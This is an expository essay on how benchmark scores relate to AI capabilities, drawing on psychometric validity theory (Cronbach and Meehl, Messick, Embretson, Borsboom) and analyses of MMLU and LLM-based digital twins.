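# Process-defined and outcome-defined constructs in AI capability measurement

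## What benchmark scores are taken to measure, and two ways to define it

Researchers measure what AI systems can do mainly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the percentage of items the system gets right. Companies that release a new language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) publish its scores in mathematics, programming, science and other subjects, and readers take them to show what the model can do.

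When people say a benchmark score shows that a model has a capability, they may mean that the model gets results of a certain kind by any method, or that it gets them in a certain way, such as by reasoning or planning rather than reproducing something from its training data. Psychologists have argued about a version of this choice in tests of people since the 1950s, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their vocabulary.

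### From a score to an ability

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes it as a task (answering the problems) and a metric (whether the answer exactly matches the correct one) that together stand for a phenomenon, "multi-step mathematical reasoning". Psychologists would call this phenomenon a construct, which is an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly.

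Suppose a system scores 94% on an addition test. This shows only that it answered 94% of these items correctly, with this wording, on this occasion. The claim that it can do arithmetic also covers sums that were not on the test, other ways of wording the question, and probably subtraction and multiplication. It also attributes the correct answers to a lasting property of the system. The step from the score to the ability is therefore an inference, and any part of it can fail. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's results on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Scores can also be too low for reasons unrelated to the construct. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review require a specific output format, and a model can lose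 marks on them for how it lays out its answer.

Researchers often infer capabilities from benchmark scores without justifying the inference. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes them for reporting benchmark results as if these were synonymous with general capabilities. Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the articles they reviewed define the phenomenon they test, but they judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% of the articles offer evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to. The sample comes from leading conferences and leaves out benchmarks that companies release on their own, so the figures describe academic practice and may not hold for the industry.

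### Two definitions of "can add"

Two systems take the same addition test. One, the column adder, uses a general method of lining up the digits, adding each column from the right and carrying. The other looks up each answer in a large table of sums it has seen before. Every item on the test is in the table, so both systems get full marks, which raises the question of whether both can add.

An outcome-defined construct is the achievement of a stated result on stated tasks under stated conditions, by any means. On this definition, a system can add if it gives the right totals for a certain range of sums. If the table covers that range, the table system can add exactly as well as the column adder. If the range extends beyond the table, the table system starts to fail, and it no longer counts as able to add because its answers are wrong, not because it uses a table. A claim that a system has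 an outcome-defined ability is therefore incomplete until the range is stated.

A process-defined construct is the ability to produce answers by a specified kind of operation, so a right answer reached another way does not count. Under such a definition, being able to add might mean combining digits by place value and carrying. The table system cannot add in this sense, even if its table grows to hold every sum anyone will ever want. A process definition is difficult to write because someone has to decide which operations count and how precisely to specify them. If only the column method counts, a child who counts on her fingers cannot add. A broader definition that accepts any general procedure has to state how much lookup the procedure may include, since most people who use the column method memorized the single-digit sums.

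Educational testing has long used both kinds of definition. In a chapter of Ercikan and Pellegrino's *Validation of Score Meaning for the Next Generation of Assessments* (2017), the measurement theorists Michael Kane and Robert Mislevy place score interpretations on a continuum. Near one end, the tester fits an explicit model of how people perform a narrow kind of task. In their example, two-digit addition, the model might have separate parameters for adding single digits and for handling carries. Near the other end are broad traits such as quantitative reasoning. Testers understand these traits largely through the kinds of problem a person can solve, and nobody has a single process model for them.

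The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the main professional code for test developers in the United States, also allows for both definitions. Under it, developers of a test meant to measure mathematical reasoning should find out whether people reason about the material or just follow an algorithm that fits only those items. But the code also covers cases where several routes lead to the answer and the construct concerns only whether the person solved the problem.

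### Three questions about process

Disputes over whether a model "really" adds or reasons tend to mix up three questions: whether the process is part of what the word means, whether the process is only evidence about results, and whether it has to be the process humans use.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines reasoning as adaptive multi-step computation and concludes that an evaluation should reflect the sequential process by which a model produces its answers. Under this definition, a model that earns a perfect score by looking up the answers has not reasoned, however useful those answers may be.

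Someone who rejects the process definition can still want to know about the process. Suppose a shopkeeper cares only that her till gives correct totals. If she learns that it looks them up in a table, she has reason to worry about the next unusual order. The table matters to her only as evidence about future results, so she would stop worrying if somebody could assure her that it holds every sum she will ever need. That assurance would not satisfy someone who holds the process definition. One way to find out which view somebody holds is therefore to ask whether complete assurance about the results would satisfy them.

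Published remarks about process are often hard to classify by this test. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can reach a right answer through memorisation, spurious correlation, or a flawed chain of steps whose errors happen to cancel. These are reasons to distrust a score under either definition. Bean and colleagues write that for many phenomena the process is "equally as important as whether the correct answer was reached". This remark comes from their advice on contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data. Contamination matters even to someone who cares only about results, because the score will then overstate how well the model does on fresh items. Elsewhere they give "repeating memorised answers is not reasoning" as an example of a definition that sets boundaries, and this example does make the process part of what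 "reasoning" means.

A process definition can require a general method without requiring a human one. A pocket calculator adds by a general method, but its logic circuits work on binary digits, which is nothing like what a schoolchild does on paper. It therefore meets a definition that requires a general method but not one that requires the human method. Which definition is more useful depends on the purpose. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts software engineers, who might measure a model's mathematical abilities to find out how accurate it will be in a particular application, with cognitive scientists, who might measure them to study similarities to and differences from human cognition. The human process is central to the cognitive scientists' purpose but irrelevant to the engineers'. When a test was written for people, it is easy to assume that caring about the process means caring about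 the human process, because the test's writers never had to consider any other kind of test-taker.

### What validity theory adds

Psychologists call these problems of validity. In the older and simpler sense, a test is valid if it measures what it is said to measure. Many theorists now apply the term to interpretations of test scores instead, and call an interpretation valid if evidence supports it.

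In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association developed the idea of construct validity while working out what test developers should investigate before publishing a test. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains when a test needs construct validation. Some tests are used only to predict a criterion. An employer may not care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, only whether the block test score predicts something the employer does care about, which a correlation can show. Other tests are samples from a defined body of content. Construct validation is necessary when nobody accepts any criterion or body of content as an adequate definition of the quality being tested. By that rule, a test of "reasoning" needs it, while an addition test read as a sample from a stated range of sums hardly does.

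Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, an interlocking system of laws in which the construct occurs. The laws may connect observable things with each other, constructs with observable things, or constructs with other constructs, and at least some of them must involve something observable. Their example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation can be used to predict sweating without any interpretation, but the claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to be weighed against other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. The investigator then finds that the scores correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or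 vocational aims. These results make anxiety a fairly good explanation of the scores and ambition a poor one.

In the network approach, watching how people perform a test is only one of several kinds of evidence, although Cronbach and Meehl rate it highly as an informal method. They cite a study which found in this way that a Navy aptitude test involved two abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. The approach allows a construct to be a process but doesn't require it. Whether it is one depends on the theory, and people may use one name while holding different theories. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of A, who uses "aggressiveness" for overt assault, and B, who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces B that a test measures aggressiveness convinces A that it does not. The disagreement over the table system also comes from using one name under different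 theories.

Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) combined the separate kinds of validity into one. It treats validity as a property of the meaning of the scores, not of the test, and distinguishes six aspects. Four concern content coverage, the fit between the scoring and the structure of the construct, how far the scores generalize, and the consequences of using them. The other two, the substantive and external aspects, bear most directly on process.

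The substantive aspect concerns what test-takers do between reading an item and answering it. It requires a theory of the processes that produce the answers and empirical evidence that people use those processes. Messick draws here on the psychologist Susan Embretson's idea of construct representation. The evidence can come from asking people to think aloud, from eye movements, from response times or from mathematical models of the task. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies the same requirement to language models, arguing that the mechanisms that generate the outputs should match the processes assumed when interpreting the score. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) require less in *Large language model psychometrics*, where they use "construct" for a systematic pattern in a model's responses without claiming that a psychological state underlies it.

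The external aspect concerns how scores relate to other measures. Scores should correlate strongly with other measures of the same construct and less strongly with measures of different ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern by ranking 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Among the capability benchmarks, rankings often agreed as strongly between concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, as within them. One benchmark of social bias, scored for accuracy, agreed better with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. These results are a serious problem for reading benchmark labels literally. Reasoning and knowledge may still be distinct, because the models ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and if bigger models do better at nearly everything, distinct abilities will produce similar rankings. The correlations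 of an addition score also couldn't distinguish the column adder from the table system, since both have the same score.

Researchers disagree about how much a tester needs evidence about processes. Messick thought that studying processes directly might provide the most illuminating evidence, but he held that validity requires no single form of evidence as long as the overall pattern of correlations is defensible. Ercikan and Pellegrino write that other types of evidence have "questionable value" without support from response processes. That seems right for claims about how people think but too strong for claims about what they can accomplish, for which the *Standards* allow arguments with no reference to the process.

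Messick also names two ways a test can go wrong. One is construct underrepresentation, where the test is too narrow. Yang and Embretson, in *Construct Validity and Cognitive Diagnostic Assessment*, give the example of a quantitative reasoning test made up entirely of algebra problems. The other is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the construct causes differences in scores. Heavy language demands in the same test would lower the scores of people who read the language poorly. Irrelevant influences can also raise scores, as when some readers already know a passage in a reading test well. A benchmark item that appeared in a model's training data can raise the model's score in much the same way.

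Whether lookup is irrelevant, however, depends on the construct. The table system's whole score is construct-irrelevant if we define addition by its process, but none of it is if we define addition by results over the range the table covers. Messick called the question of what counts as irrelevant "tricky and contentious". He held that reading skill contaminates a test of subject knowledge but is relevant if the aim is only to predict performance in a job that needs both.

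Psychologists and AI researchers have since differed mainly over what role to give the process. Embretson separates the study of how people solve items from the study of how their scores relate to other measures. Denny Borsboom and his co-authors insist that the attribute must exist and produce the scores, a realist position that the review *Primacy of theory?* contrasts with Cronbach and Meehl's network. Some AI researchers define a capability purely by results, some try to estimate general abilities that would explain success across many tasks, and some ask whether competence requires anything like human processing. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats final answers, written-out reasoning and checks on intermediate steps as complementary, each supporting a different class of claim about reasoning. People who accept this can still disagree about which class "this model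 can reason" belongs to.

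## Construct representation and nomothetic span

Embretson, who has also published as Susan E. Whitely, divided construct validity into two parts in a 1983 paper. In *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence*, a later chapter on generating test items by computer, she criticizes the older approach because the evidence Cronbach and Meehl asked for can accumulate only after somebody has built the test. That evidence helps explain what a finished test measures but doesn't guide the people writing the items.

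She called the first part construct representation. It concerns the processes, strategies and knowledge that test-takers use to solve the items, which Messick later covered in his substantive aspect. Researchers study it by changing the items and observing the effect on the answers. In mental rotation tasks, for example, people judge whether two drawings show the same object turned to different angles. If people turn the object in their minds much as they would by hand, items with larger angles should take longer and be harder. *Validating Test Score Interpretations Using Time Information* cites studies in which the angle predicted both response time and difficulty. It adds that this kind of evidence is harder to get for reading and reasoning, where several processes contribute and there may be no single model of them.

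The second part, nomothetic span, is the pattern of relations between test scores and other measures across test-takers. Researchers study it through correlations, for example by checking whether people who do well on this test also do well on other tests or at school. They need a group of test-takers because they can't compute a correlation across test-takers from one person or one model.

Embretson expected construct representation to shape nomothetic span. Her main example is the matrix problem, a grid of figures with one missing, where the test-taker must work out the rules linking the figures. Items with many rules burden working memory, and items with abstract rules also require a capacity for abstraction. A test with both kinds of item should therefore correlate with measures of both capacities, while a test without the abstract items should have fewer correlates. Embretson wanted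 to predict these correlations from what the items demand, whereas researchers using Cronbach and Meehl's network could discover them after the fact.

Construct representation corresponds only loosely to process-defined constructs, and nomothetic span does not correspond to outcome-defined ones. A tester can check an outcome-defined ability to add by sampling sums from the stated range, without correlating the scores with anything. An addition test might also correlate well with school grades without showing which sums a pupil can do. Construct representation is useful under either definition, since knowing that carrying makes sums harder helps to predict which new sums pupils will get wrong. But discovering that pupils carry when they add doesn't settle whether carrying is part of what "addition" means.

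### Predicting which items are hard

To connect processes with test results, Embretson used item response models. These give the probability that a certain test-taker answers a certain item correctly. In the two-parameter version,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the test-taker has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises as ability increases. An item with low discrimination hardly separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Researchers estimate all these numbers from a large table of right and wrong answers. The model contains no explanation of why one item is harder than another.

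The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer introduced in 1973, adds an explanation. It gives all items the same discrimination and replaces each item's separate difficulty with a weighted sum:

b = constant + (weight 1 × demand 1) + (weight 2 × demand 2) + …

The researcher decides in advance which demands matter and codes each item for its level of each demand. The statistical model then estimates each demand's weight from the answers.

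Suppose a researcher thinks that the difficulty of a sum depends on the number of columns and the number of carries. She fits the model and gets a constant of −3 and weights of 0.5 per column and 1 per carry (these numbers are invented). The table gives the difficulty of four sums and the chance that a pupil with an ability of 0.5 gets each one right if discrimination is 1.

| Sum | Columns | Carries | Difficulty | Chance of a right answer |
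|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 + 45 | 2 | 0 | −2.0 | 92% |
| 231 + 456 | 3 | 0 | −1.5 | 88% |
| 47 + 38 | 2 | 1 | −1.0 | 82% |
| 278 + 456 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |

The researcher can make such a prediction for an arithmetic problem that no pupil has tried. She can also test her theory by estimating a separate difficulty for every item and checking how closely the weighted sums match these estimates.

A good match still leaves room for other explanations. If the pupils in a class all look up their answers in tables like the one in the previous section, each with different gaps, their mistakes depend only on which sums are missing. The weight for carries should then be near zero, unless the gaps happen to fall mostly on sums with carries. In that case the weight will be large even though no pupil carries. To rule this out, the researcher has to vary the number of carries while keeping the sums as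 similar as possible in every other way. It also helps if response times or eye movements support the same theory.

Embretson designed her Abstract Reasoning Test, a set of matrix problems, in this way. She started from a theory by Carpenter, Just and Shell, who had used eye-tracking, experiments and a computer simulation to study how people solve such problems. They proposed that people try simple rules first and move on to complex ones only when the simple ones fail, so items with more rules and higher-level rules put more load on memory. Yang and Embretson tested this on 150 of her items. Memory load and the number of distinct elements in the figures together explained 57.5% of the variance in item difficulty. Differences in how the figures were drawn, such as overlapping or distorted shapes, explained only another 3.6 percentage points.

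In a separate analysis of 90 items, Embretson compared models on an index where the full two-parameter model, with 180 item parameters, scores 1. A linear logistic model with seven parameters scored about .71. Letting discrimination as well as difficulty depend on the coded features raised the index only to about .74. A model with separate parameters for each of the 30 item designs reached .94, so, as Embretson acknowledges, the theory doesn't account for all the differences between designs. The weights still make sense. Each additional rule made an item harder by about 0.7 on the ability scale, with no significant effect on discrimination, while fused, distorted or overlaid shapes made items worse at separating good reasoners from poor ones.

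*Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* (Loe, Sun and colleagues, 2018) examines both construct representation and nomothetic span. It presents software that generates number series from five coded operations. Solving 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 takes little more than spotting the doubling, while 2, 15, 4, 17, 7, 19, 11, 21, 16 interleaves two series, one of them with growing steps. All five operations predicted difficulty, which supports the paper's account of what the items demand, and so their construct representation. The evidence for nomothetic span is that scores had moderate to high correlations with a general ability test, including a high correlation with its letter and number series.

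### Two tests of spatial folding

Embretson (1996), in *Cognitive Design Principles and the Successful Performer*, asked whether changing what items demand changes what the scores correlate with. She compared two tests in which the test-taker sees an unfolded shape and decides which solid object it would make. People can often avoid mentally folding the shape by describing its markings in words and eliminating answers with a detail that doesn't match. This strategy eliminates many wrong answers in the older test, the Space Relations Test of the Differential Aptitude Battery. Embretson designed her own Spatial Learning Ability Test so that the strategy can't rule out wrong answers, and she controlled how much rotating and folding each item required.

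She recruited 209 undergraduates and randomly assigned each to take either her test or the older one, because students who took both might carry a strategy over from the first to the second. Both groups then took eight reference tests of spatial and verbal ability. After she removed outliers, 97 students remained in the group that took her test and 90 in the other.

One of the reference tests required students to translate symbols into language to judge simple sentences. Embretson used it to measure linguistic coding, the skill of putting things into words, which she thought people would need to solve spatial items verbally. She then fitted a factor model, which explains the correlations among many tests by a few underlying factors. In her model, linguistic coding could influence all the spatial tests, and the model fitted better than one without this influence (.96 against .91 on an index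 with a maximum of 1).

In this model, Embretson's test loaded .33 on linguistic coding and the older test loaded .52. On spatial visualization, the ability to carry out complex manipulations such as folding, her test loaded .74 and the older one .68. Letting both tests also depend on verbal reasoning didn't significantly improve the model's fit. Embretson concluded that designing items around a theory of the process can change a test's nomothetic span.

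The simple correlations give much less support. Scores on the linguistic coding test correlated .44 with her test and .41 with the older one, a difference slightly opposite to the expected direction. Of the three other verbal tests, only the inference test showed a noticeable gap in the expected direction (.21 against .32). The contrast therefore rests on the factor model. Embretson also reports no significance test for the difference between .33 and .52, and with fewer than a hundred students in each group, chance could account for much of a gap that size. Her earlier work on item difficulty and response times is better evidence that the redesigned items involve less verbal processing. The 1996 study adds some evidence that correlations change when the process changes, but the change may be hard to see in the simple correlations.

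### What makes an MMLU question hard

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from high-school economics to formal logic. Its single total score has been widely used to measure general capability. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, applied Embretson's kind of analysis to it. They used the two-parameter model to estimate the difficulty of every question from the answers of 1,000 open-weight models, then tried to predict difficulty from nine features of the question's text. Some features, such as the depth of the chain of logical and causal terms, are supposed to reflect reasoning. Others, such as rare words and the density of named entities (such as people, places and organizations), are supposed to reflect fact retrieval. The rest cover grammar, concreteness, nesting of meaning and negation.

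Together the nine features explained 3.57% of the variance in difficulty, far less than the 57.5% that Yang and Embretson obtained. The comparison is unfair to Paquin and Jain, however, because Embretson's items were all of one type and she built them from the features she later used to predict their difficulty. *Exploring the Influence of Item Characteristics in a Spatial Reasoning Task* argues that each item type needs its own model of difficulty, and MMLU mixes 57 subjects. Paquin and Jain also predicted difficulty from a small language model's numerical summary of each question and its answer options. This explained about 13% of the variance, and the question's subject alone explained about as much. They treat 13% as the ceiling for any prediction from text, but the true ceiling is probably higher, since a larger model might well do better.

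From this analysis, Paquin and Jain conclude that the total score "primarily evaluates a model's factual retrieval capacity" and not its reasoning. Their conclusion depends on the working hypothesis that STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) questions generally require more reasoning and non-STEM questions more recall. About 78% of the questions are non-STEM. They admit that this division is imperfect, since college biology requires a lot of memorization and formal logic, which counts as non-STEM, requires reasoning.

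Their own figures give this conclusion little support. When they fitted a model with separate abilities for STEM and non-STEM questions, the two abilities correlated at .965, which means they share about 93% of their variance across the AI models tested. The correlation is reliably below 1, and the two-ability model predicted held-out answers better than a one-ability model. But if one ability is retrieval and the other reasoning, the AI models that are good at one are nearly always good at the other.

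The text features don't fit the division either. Questions with deeper reasoning chains were harder, but by almost the same amount in both groups (a slope of .060 in STEM and .062 outside it). Questions on the same subject resemble each other, so the 14,042 questions provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. After Paquin and Jain corrected for this and for making nine comparisons, only the effect of named entities still differed between the groups. Named entities made STEM questions harder and had an estimated effect of zero on the others. Paquin and Jain interpret entities as constraints on the reasoning in STEM questions and as cues that help recall elsewhere, but if entities helped recall, one would expect them to make the non-STEM questions easier. Rare words, their other measure of retrieval, also predicted difficulty only in STEM, which supposedly depends less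 on retrieval, though the difference between the groups did not hold after the corrections.

Paquin and Jain also show that 22% of the top 50 models by total score would drop out of the top 50 if ranked on STEM questions alone. This may matter to someone choosing a model for engineering work. It provides little evidence about retrieval and reasoning, because about 22% also dropped out when Paquin and Jain used random groups of 19 subjects, the same number as in STEM.

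MMLU may still be mostly a test of knowledge. Paquin and Jain cite a finding by Wang and colleagues that asking models to reason step by step does not improve their MMLU scores and sometimes lowers them, but helps a lot on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor. This finding seems to be better evidence for Paquin and Jain's conclusion than their own regressions, because Wang and colleagues changed how the models worked on the questions and observed the effect on the scores.

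A deeper problem is that features of a question may not reveal a model's processes at all. Paquin and Jain took most of their features from theories about people. Long grammatical dependencies strain human readers, and the concreteness scores are human ratings. A model might find such questions hard for a different reason, for example because similar ones are rarer in its training data. Embretson could vary her features separately, but Paquin and Jain had to use existing questions, so a question with many named entities may also differ from others in topic, source and style. Their measure of reasoning depth also has weak support. On GSM8K, it was only weakly related (.155) to the number of calculation steps after they controlled for length, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, it did not track human ratings of difficulty.

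Scoring can also produce patterns that look like evidence about processes. Paquin and Jain found that the better a model was, the more its accuracy fell as reasoning depth increased, with a correlation of −.77 between ability and the effect of depth. But simulated data with no such effect gave −.90, because questions with four options have a guessing floor of 25%, and weak models already near it have little room to fall. After they built the floor into the response model, a small effect remained. They also tried to put the text features inside the response model, as the linear logistic approach does, but discarded the results because two of the nine contrasts between STEM and non-STEM changed sign when they ran the fitting procedure for longer.

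In this analysis, a few surface features are slightly related to difficulty, and the relation differs somewhat between groups of subjects. This helps someone decide whether to report MMLU as one score or two, but it doesn't show whether a model that answers a physics question reasoned its way to the answer or remembered it.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Embretson's distinction has a different use in social science. Some researchers give a language model information about a person and ask it to answer survey questions as that person would. They call the result a digital twin. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) ask whether the twins' answers can replace those of real people, which they say requires similarity in both construct representation and nomothetic span. The human process is the standard here because the purpose is to learn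 about humans.

Their first study examines construct representation through word associations. It compares the words that people and three language models give in response to cues about personality, stereotypes and morality. Both sets of associations formed networks with tight clusters, and the models' clusters overlapped with the human ones more than expected by chance. But people and models shared fewer than half of the words in the networks. Human associations also better predicted how pleasant, arousing or concrete other people find a word. The study uses "construct representation" more loosely than Embretson did. She meant the processes by which people solve particular items, whereas a network pooled over many responses describes how the output is organized, and different processes could produce the same organization.

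The second study comes closer to her method, although Zhang and Ma present it as a comparison with known human results. They used data from 2,058 Americans who had taken part in classic experiments on judgment, in which a small change to a question shifts people's answers. The twins matched the human answers with 68% to 72% accuracy, but the six models reproduced between 5 and 11 of the 16 such effects in the human data. In one experiment, people see an arbitrary number before estimating how many African countries there are, and their estimates shift towards that number. Three of the models correctly answered 54 at least 93% of the time, whatever number came first. In another experiment, the best strategy is always to bet on the more likely outcome. Every model did this, compared with 30% of people. These are strong signs of a different process, because people reacted when the experimenters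 changed one feature of the item and the models did not.

To test nomothetic span, Zhang and Ma had four models fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire on behalf of the same Americans, then checked whether the twins' personality scores correlated with other psychological scales as the real people's scores do. The match was best when the prompt contained everything known about the person, nearly as good with only the information most closely related to personality, and clearly worse with demographic facts alone. Some of this success may come from the prompt itself, because a person's answers to related questionnaires already contain much of the pattern that the twin has to reproduce.

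Even so, over half of the items differed significantly between people and twins in how strongly they were connected to the other items for the same trait. In a second dataset, with a 60-item questionnaire and 702 people, fewer than half did. Zhang and Ma conclude that similar correlations with outside measures do not establish that two sets of scores measure the same thing. Embretson predicts correlations from process, and their results are a good reason not to infer process from correlations. A twin can approximate the human correlations without answering any single item as a person would, because the model has learned which traits go together.

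The results were similar in the fourth study, which examined free text. Richer information about a person generally brought the content of the twins' English writing closer to what people wrote, for instance in how nostalgic or threatened it sounded, but it did not make the style more human. The twins still mentioned fewer named people and places than people did, and their texts varied less in length. In a smaller Chinese sample of 42 students, richer information helped some models and made one worse.

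### What counts as a population of models

Nomothetic span depends on who takes the test. For human tests, researchers can usually specify a population, such as adults in one country, and draw a sample from it. People in the sample may share schools or relatives, but most are separate cases. Language models are often not separate cases, because developers often make new models by further training an existing one. The 1,000 models in Paquin and Jain's analysis contain 869 distinct sets of weights, which cover only 50 combinations of model family and size.

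Relatedness among models makes correlations look more certain than they are. With 1,000 independent test-takers, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about .03. If the variants within each of the 50 groups behaved identically, there would effectively be only 50 test-takers, and the standard error would be about .14. Variants do differ, so the right figure lies somewhere in between. Paquin and Jain repeated some of their analyses with the 869 distinct models. The correlation between ability and the effect of reasoning depth barely changed, but the share of the top 50 that would drop out on STEM questions rose from 22% to 28.8%. Even with duplicates removed, the sample still contains related models from the same families.

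Relatedness among models can also inflate estimates of reliability. Paquin and Jain split their models at random into two halves and estimated the difficulty of each question separately in each half. The two sets of estimates correlated at .992, but close relatives end up in both halves, so this partly compares model families with themselves. When Paquin and Jain compared estimates from 99 early models with estimates from 606 recent ones, the correlation fell to .832. That is still high, but it suggests that which questions are hard depends to some extent on which models are tested.

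The correlations between tests also depend on which models are included. As with the benchmark rankings that Desai and colleagues compared, mixing large models with small ones can make even distinct abilities correlate. The same tests could correlate much more weakly across models of similar size, some trained mainly for mathematics and some for general knowledge. The .965 correlation between STEM and non-STEM ability therefore reflects the models on this leaderboard as much as it reflects MMLU, and the same caution applies to attempts to extract general capabilities from leaderboards.

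Families may also differ in construct representation, which a pooled analysis would hide. Paquin and Jain compared models of similar overall ability from different families. Taking the Llama family as the reference, they found that 30% of the questions were noticeably easier or harder than expected for the Yi family, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. Differences in process could explain this, but so could differences in training data. In either case, a single difficulty estimated for each question over all 1,000 models is an average that may not describe any family well.

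Digital twins made with one model are an extreme case of shared ancestry. Zhang and Ma used a single model to create twins of 2,058 people, so they have 2,058 prompts but only one test-taker. The correlations across the twins reflect how that model translates information about people into answers. Researchers can compare these correlations with those across real people, but can't use them to learn how language models differ from one another.

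## The causal theory of validity and its demand to explain responses

The evidence that language models' scores measure a particular ability is mostly correlational, and on one theory of validity, correlations are not enough to show this. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer is valid for temperature because temperature is real and warmer air makes the mercury rise. An intelligence test is valid only if people differ in intelligence and those differences make their scores differ. If something else makes the scores differ, the test measures that instead.

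Borsboom and colleagues concluded that people who validate a test should study the processes through which the attribute affects scores, rather than the attribute's relations to other attributes. Their argument is probably the strongest in psychometrics for asking how a test-taker produces its answers.

### Why correlations are not enough

Borsboom sets out the argument at length in his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. Suppose we record the loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning during a storm. The two sets of readings will probably correlate perfectly, since both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance. We can infer the brightness from the loudness, but a microphone does not measure light. Similarly, height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. In the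 social sciences nearly everything correlates with everything else, so if validity were a matter of correlation, every test would be slightly valid for every attribute.

A correlation also depends on which things one measures. If an accurate meter stick is used only on rods of equal length, its readings can't correlate with the lengths, because neither varies. The stick still measures length. The causal theory accounts for this because it requires only that the readings would differ if the lengths did. Likewise, an addition test could be valid even if its scores correlated with nothing across a group of models that all add equally well.

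Borsboom objects that Cronbach and Meehl's networks give a term a meaning without ensuring that it refers to anything. Meaning and reference can differ, as with "the morning star" and "the evening star", which have different meanings but both refer to Venus. In a network, "intelligence" might mean whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behavior. Too many attributes fit that description, and some are plainly not intelligence. Physicists may have theories precise enough to single out one quantity, but psychologists don't. Borsboom concludes that a tester has to claim that a real attribute underlies the scores. A match between predicted and observed correlations then supports that claim but doesn't itself make the test valid.

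The same objection applies to recent correlational work on benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* requires scores on mathematics benchmarks to correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on geography or history trivia. Two mathematics benchmarks could pass this check merely because the same models had seen both sets of problems in training.

### Validity as a property of the test

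Messick and most later theorists apply "valid" to interpretations of scores. Borsboom wants to apply it to tests again, and illustrates why with a "number test" whose only item is an instruction to write down a number between 70 and 130. Someone could interpret the scores as measuring no psychological attribute, and support this by showing that they don't correlate with IQ or extraversion. That interpretation would be valid even though the test obviously isn't. Borsboom thinks the only interpretations at issue have the form "test X measures attribute Y", and that calling one valid adds nothing to calling it true.

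In an earlier paper, *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh had already called a test valid if the statement that its scores measure the attribute is true. But they found that theories of measurement disagree about what "measures" means, and concluded that the meaning of validity was partly a matter of choice. Borsboom withdrew that conclusion in his dissertation, where he used the causal account to define "measures".

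On this view, a test either measures an attribute or doesn't, and how well it measures it is a separate question of precision and bias. Borsboom gives the example of judging the genetic quality of grass seed by the height of the grass. Better seed grows taller grass, so the test is valid. If a gardener has just mown half the lawn, the height also depends on where the mower went, so the test is still valid for seed quality but is now also valid for the mower's presence.

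This makes the theory more permissive than it first appears. Suppose that both reasoning skill and exposure to leaked test items raise models' scores on a benchmark. The benchmark is then a valid measure of both. Someone choosing between two models needs to know how much of the gap in their scores comes from each, but the definition doesn't determine this. Borsboom leaves that question to other psychometric methods. He generally advises choosing test-takers who do not vary in the unwanted attribute or blocking its effect. For a benchmark, that could mean writing new items that none of the models has seen.

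### What validation should study

In Embretson's terms, Borsboom wants validation to put construct representation before nomothetic span. He complains that researchers tabulate correlations and check that they go in the right direction, when they should be explaining how differences in the attribute produce differences in answers. Natural scientists seldom build an instrument without some idea of how it will work, so they rarely have to find out afterwards what it measures. He cites Embretson's spatial tests as a good example from psychology, along with research that groups children by the strategy they use to predict which way a balance scale will tip.

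He exempts tests used only for prediction. The developers of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire, chose its items for how well they predicted psychiatric diagnoses. Such a test can be very useful without measuring any single attribute. Prediction and measurement even conflict, because items that measure the same attribute correlate with one another, so each new one adds little to a prediction. A developer who wants the best prediction will therefore look for items that overlap as little as possible. If a company uses a benchmark only to predict how many customer questions a model will answer correctly, the causal theory doesn't apply unless someone also claims that the score measures reasoning.

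### Differences between people and processes within them

The demand for processes is hard to meet because most ability tests are designed to compare people. The ability θ in an item response model is a latent variable, which researchers infer from the answers and can't observe directly. It explains why some people do better than others, but Borsboom argues that it need not correspond to anything that happens inside any of them.

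He imagines Einstein taking an intelligence test and reaching the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. Einstein reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries a few rules, realizes that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes down 13. A full account of this process would include perception, memory and insight, but not intelligence as a further step. Intelligence instead explains why Einstein scores higher than John, a less gifted test-taker.

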